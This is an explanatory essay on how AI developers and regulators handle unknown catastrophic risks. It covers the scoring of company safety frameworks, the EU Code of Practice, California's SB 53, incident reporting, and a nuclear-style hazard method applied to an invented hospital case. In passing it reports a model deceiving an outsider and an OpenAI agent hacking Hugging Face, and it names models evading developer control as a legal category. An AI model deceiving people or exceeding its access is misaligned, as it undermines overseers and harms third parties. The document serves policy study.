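A safety framework is a company's published policy for managing catastrophic risks from its AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these documents against 65 criteria, two of which concern unknown risks. To score well on both, a company must commit to searching for such risks before release, using its own staff and outsiders. It must also explain why the searchers have enough time, access and expertise. The search can cover new kinds of risk or new routes to a known kind.

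Nine companies scored 0%. Amazon scored 10%, and G42 and NVIDIA scored 7% each, for brief remarks. NVIDIA, for example, says it may test for "emerging risks".

These scores measure only what a company promises in one document. Anthropic scored 0%, yet it runs open-ended audits with Petri. But a company can quietly drop a practice it never promised. An earlier version of OpenAI's framework included a "dedicated workstream" for identifying new categories of risk, but Stelling and colleagues gave a later version 0%.

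The scores also describe the policies of 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version the researchers had assessed, so its score doesn't apply to its current policy. The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and they published their reasons for each score so that others could disagree.

Companies did a little better on looking for new risks after release. Meta and Cohere scored 50%, and no other company scored above 25%. Meta was the only company to explain in much detail what it would do after finding a new risk.

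The frameworks are just as weak on measuring risk. All twelve scored 0% for stating a numerical probability and severity for the risk the developer will accept. Eleven scored 0% for having a way to feed red-team findings into risk models, and NVIDIA's scored 10%.

The gap may exist partly because companies have few suitable standards to follow. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk standards date from before general-purpose models and address systems with a narrow purpose. That doesn't entirely excuse the gap, since a company could promise to give a few testers time to explore without waiting for a standard.

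### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. Signing the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply. The relevant part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, names four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
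- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

Signatories must also list other risks, starting from five very broad types, such as risks to public health and to society as a whole. In doing so, they must consider what they know from monitoring, serious incidents and near misses. This is the main duty that covers hazards outside the four named categories.

The Code covers only "systemic" risks, which must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. If pharmacists in one hospital stopped checking an AI assistant's work, the risk would almost certainly not qualify. Even if this happened in a thousand hospitals, a company could argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models, because people have always trusted reliable machines too much.

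For each risk on its list, a signatory must write scenarios, test the model, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The tests must include open-ended ones that look for unexpected behaviours. This is more than most frameworks promise, but the Code doesn't require any testing that starts without a risk in mind. A team exploring a model's hacking abilities might still stumble on something unrelated, much as the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment did.

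The estimate can be a rating such as "moderate" instead of a number. However, the company must leave a safety margin for uncertainty in its assessment, and one factor the Code gives as an example is how accurate similar past assessments have been. By that standard, the margin should be large, given the record of reactors and rockets, but the Code doesn't say how to calculate it.

A signatory must also report the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. It must update the report if those reasons are seriously undermined. For its most capable models, it must also do so at least every six months, with some exceptions.

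### California's SB 53

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

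The law doesn't require anyone to look for kinds of catastrophe it doesn't list. It does cover new causes of the listed kinds, since a model that evades control falls under the definition however it does so. A gradual harm, such as millions of people losing skills they need in an emergency, would be hard to describe as a single incident.

If courts give "foreseeable" its usual legal meaning, it includes hazards that a reasonable developer could have foreseen, even if the developer in question did not. It could then include a hazard that other people already knew about, but would exclude one that nobody could have predicted.

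Every year, state officials must review the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, but they don't have to review its other definitions, including that of catastrophic risk.

| Duty | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Look for risks outside the named categories | Yes, if they could be systemic | No |
| Carry out open-ended testing | Yes, for each identified risk | No |
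| Estimate probability and severity | Yes, in words or numbers | No, though developers must assess catastrophic risks |
| Learn from near misses | Yes | No |

SB 53 may even discourage voluntary promises. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A company that promises to search for unknown risks takes on a duty that a company with a vaguer framework avoids.

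### Reporting incidents and enforcing the rules

Incident reports can reveal hazards that nobody thought to test for, if the reporting rules cover them. Under the EU Code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It must report near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident, but it must use them in its own search for risks.

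California law gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer in a way that shows a much higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke deception. The July 2026 incident at AISI, one of the year's most informative surprises, doesn't seem to fit any of the four, since the model deceived an outsider and caused no known harm.

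Europe's rules may also have gaps. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the AI Act required a report of that incident but might not require reports of future ones.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office, which handles enforcement, sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

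The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff that July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. They had also warned that nobody there was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI development, and proposed a foresight unit to do so. Without such a unit, a regulator will depend heavily on companies to report what they find.

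### Joining STPA to fault trees in nuclear plants

The EU Code lists most of the activities a company needs, but leaves open how one should feed the next. Nuclear engineers have worked out part of the answer. Williams and Clark (2019), in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis*, describe the six steps of HAZCADS, which joins STPA to fault trees:

1. Gather the plant's design documents and data on its hazards.
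2. Draw a control structure that shows pipes, valves, computers and people in one diagram.
3. List the unsafe control actions.
4. Draw an ordinary fault tree, which another team can do at the same time.
5. Add the unsafe control actions to the fault tree as new events.
6. Find the combinations that cause the loss, and sort them by whether they involve hardware failures, unsafe control actions or both.

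Williams and Clark tried this on an invented but realistic system that carries heat away from a reactor through two steam generators. The ordinary fault tree gave 36 minimal cut sets for losing both generators, and the combined tree gave 256. Of the 256, 36 involved only hardware failures, 100 involved only unsafe control actions, and 120 involved both, so the plant could lose both generators without any hardware failing.

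The fault tree also let engineers concentrate on protecting ten of the 18 digital components against this particular loss, because the other eight appeared in no cut set.

HAZCADS doesn't assign probabilities to the new cut sets. Clark and Williams (2019) present a later version in *HAZCADS*, in which analysts rank events by how much the system changes when they treat an event as certain rather than impossible. They use the result to decide how strong the safeguards on each component need to be.

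To save work, HAZCADS omits the last step of STPA, in which analysts ask why somebody would take an unsafe action. EPRI leaves that question to separate methods. This makes sense for a fault tree, which needs only the event and not its explanation. At the hospital, though, omitting the step would have lost an important finding, because the fault tree already included skipped calculations but not the growing trust that led to them.

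Clark and Williams report that HAZCADS always uncovered the root cause in exercises on real plant systems with known problems. The claim appears on a slide headed "Sales Pitch" that omits the number of exercises and false alarms, so it is encouraging but not strong evidence.

### The hospital goes through the whole cycle

HAZCADS covers hazard analysis and part of risk modelling. Adding tests and incident reports turns it into a cycle, which the hospital can go through once with invented figures.

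The safety team starts with STPA and keeps its last step, which identifies loss scenarios. In one scenario, pharmacists check less carefully as they come to trust the assistant. In another, software releases a proposal when a time limit expires. The team adds an outage scenario, in which pharmacists calculate 200 doses a year by hand and nobody checks the calculations.

Next, the team puts the scenarios into a risk model, using the earlier figures of 50 dangerous proposals a year and a 1 in 10 chance that a dangerous dose harms the patient. For each scenario, the team writes down the least certain assumption, with a best guess and a pessimistic value for it.

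| Scenario | Least certain assumption | Harmful events a year, best guess | Harmful events a year, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less careful checking | Pharmacists miss 2% of dangerous proposals (pessimistic: 100%) | 0.1 | 5 |
| Outage | 1% of doses worked out by hand are dangerous (pessimistic: 5%) | 0.2 | 1 |
| Expired time limit | 1% of proposals go out unread (pessimistic: 5%) | 0.05 | 0.25 |

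The outage looks like the biggest problem under the best-guess values, but checking matters five times as much under the pessimistic ones. This is because the result depends on a miss rate that the team measured only in the first week. The model can't predict whether that rate will rise, but it shows which assumption would do the most damage if wrong, and so what to test first.

The team therefore plants 100 deliberate errors a month among the assistant's proposals. In the third month, pharmacists miss 12 of them. The 95% interval runs from about 6% to 20%, so chance is a poor explanation for the rise from 2%. The estimate for this scenario is now

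50 × 0.12 × 1/10 = 0.6 harmful events a year

The managers respond by showing pharmacists which errors they missed, and the team keeps measuring to see whether this helps.

Then a nurse notices that a frail patient's chart gives her weight as 110 kilograms. She weighs 110 pounds, about 50 kilograms, so her dose is more than twice what it should be. The nurse withholds the drug and reports a near miss. The error occurred because a clinic that recently joined the hospital records weights in pounds, and the hospital's software reads them as kilograms.

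All the earlier steps missed this. In the STPA, the team had listed a wrong weight as a possible cause, but they pictured a typing error. In the fault tree, they treated such errors as rare and unrelated. The planted errors were doses that didn't match the patient's record, but here the record was wrong, so a careful calculation would confirm the dose.

If 3,000 proposals a year are for the clinic's patients, and the mistake makes 1 in 10 of those proposals dangerous, 300 a year are dangerous. If nobody catches them, they cause 30 harmful events a year, fifty times the estimate for careless checking.

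After the near miss, the team goes back to the start of its analysis, adds the clinic's record system to the diagram, and asks what other figures arrive without their units. One is the result of the blood test for kidney function, which laboratories report in two different units. The team has found this hazard before it harms anyone because it responded to the nurse's report by looking for similar problems as well as correcting the one chart.

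### What the cycle costs

Planting 1,200 errors a year might take 100 hours if each takes five minutes to write and check. The hospital also needs a reliable way to keep a planted error from reaching a patient if a pharmacist misses it.

The tests also change what they measure. Real dangerous proposals make up 1 in 2,000, but adding the planted ones raises the figure to about 1 in 80. A pharmacist who reviews 100 proposals a day would meet one almost every day instead of once every 20 working days. That probably keeps pharmacists alert, which is good for patients, but it means the measured miss rate applies to a hospital that is running the tests. If the managers cancel the tests to save money, the miss rate may rise, and they will no longer be measuring it.

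An AI developer has to repeat much of the work for each new model. The EU Code lets companies reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, but reusing them is risky when behaviour changes as much between versions as it did between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1.

### Where the combination can still fail

Ranking can narrow the search, because a team that tests only its top-ranked scenario will never learn whether its figures for a lower one are wrong. Some testing time should therefore go to low-ranked scenarios, and some to people who follow no ranking.

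The first three steps can also all miss the same hazards if the control structure leaves out a person or system. Incident reports can reveal these hazards, as the nurse's did, but only if somebody recognises that something is wrong. For example, nobody would report an assistant for always proposing the higher of two acceptable painkiller doses.

Stelling and colleagues argue that AI developers should search for risks in advance because some harms could be irreversible, and waiting for an incident doesn't help if the first one is a catastrophe. Developers can learn from near misses, if there are any. They can also release a model to a few users first and widen access as monitoring results come in, which is one of the safeguards the EU Code suggests. Staged release limits the damage from a hazard that appears early, whatever its cause, but not from one that appears only when millions of people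 use the model.

The most common failure is that one team's findings never reach the next team. A red team may file a report that the risk modellers don't read, or an incident may lead only to a quick repair. Someone has to be responsible for passing results from one step to the next. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve frameworks clearly established a central team to coordinate all of a company's risk management.
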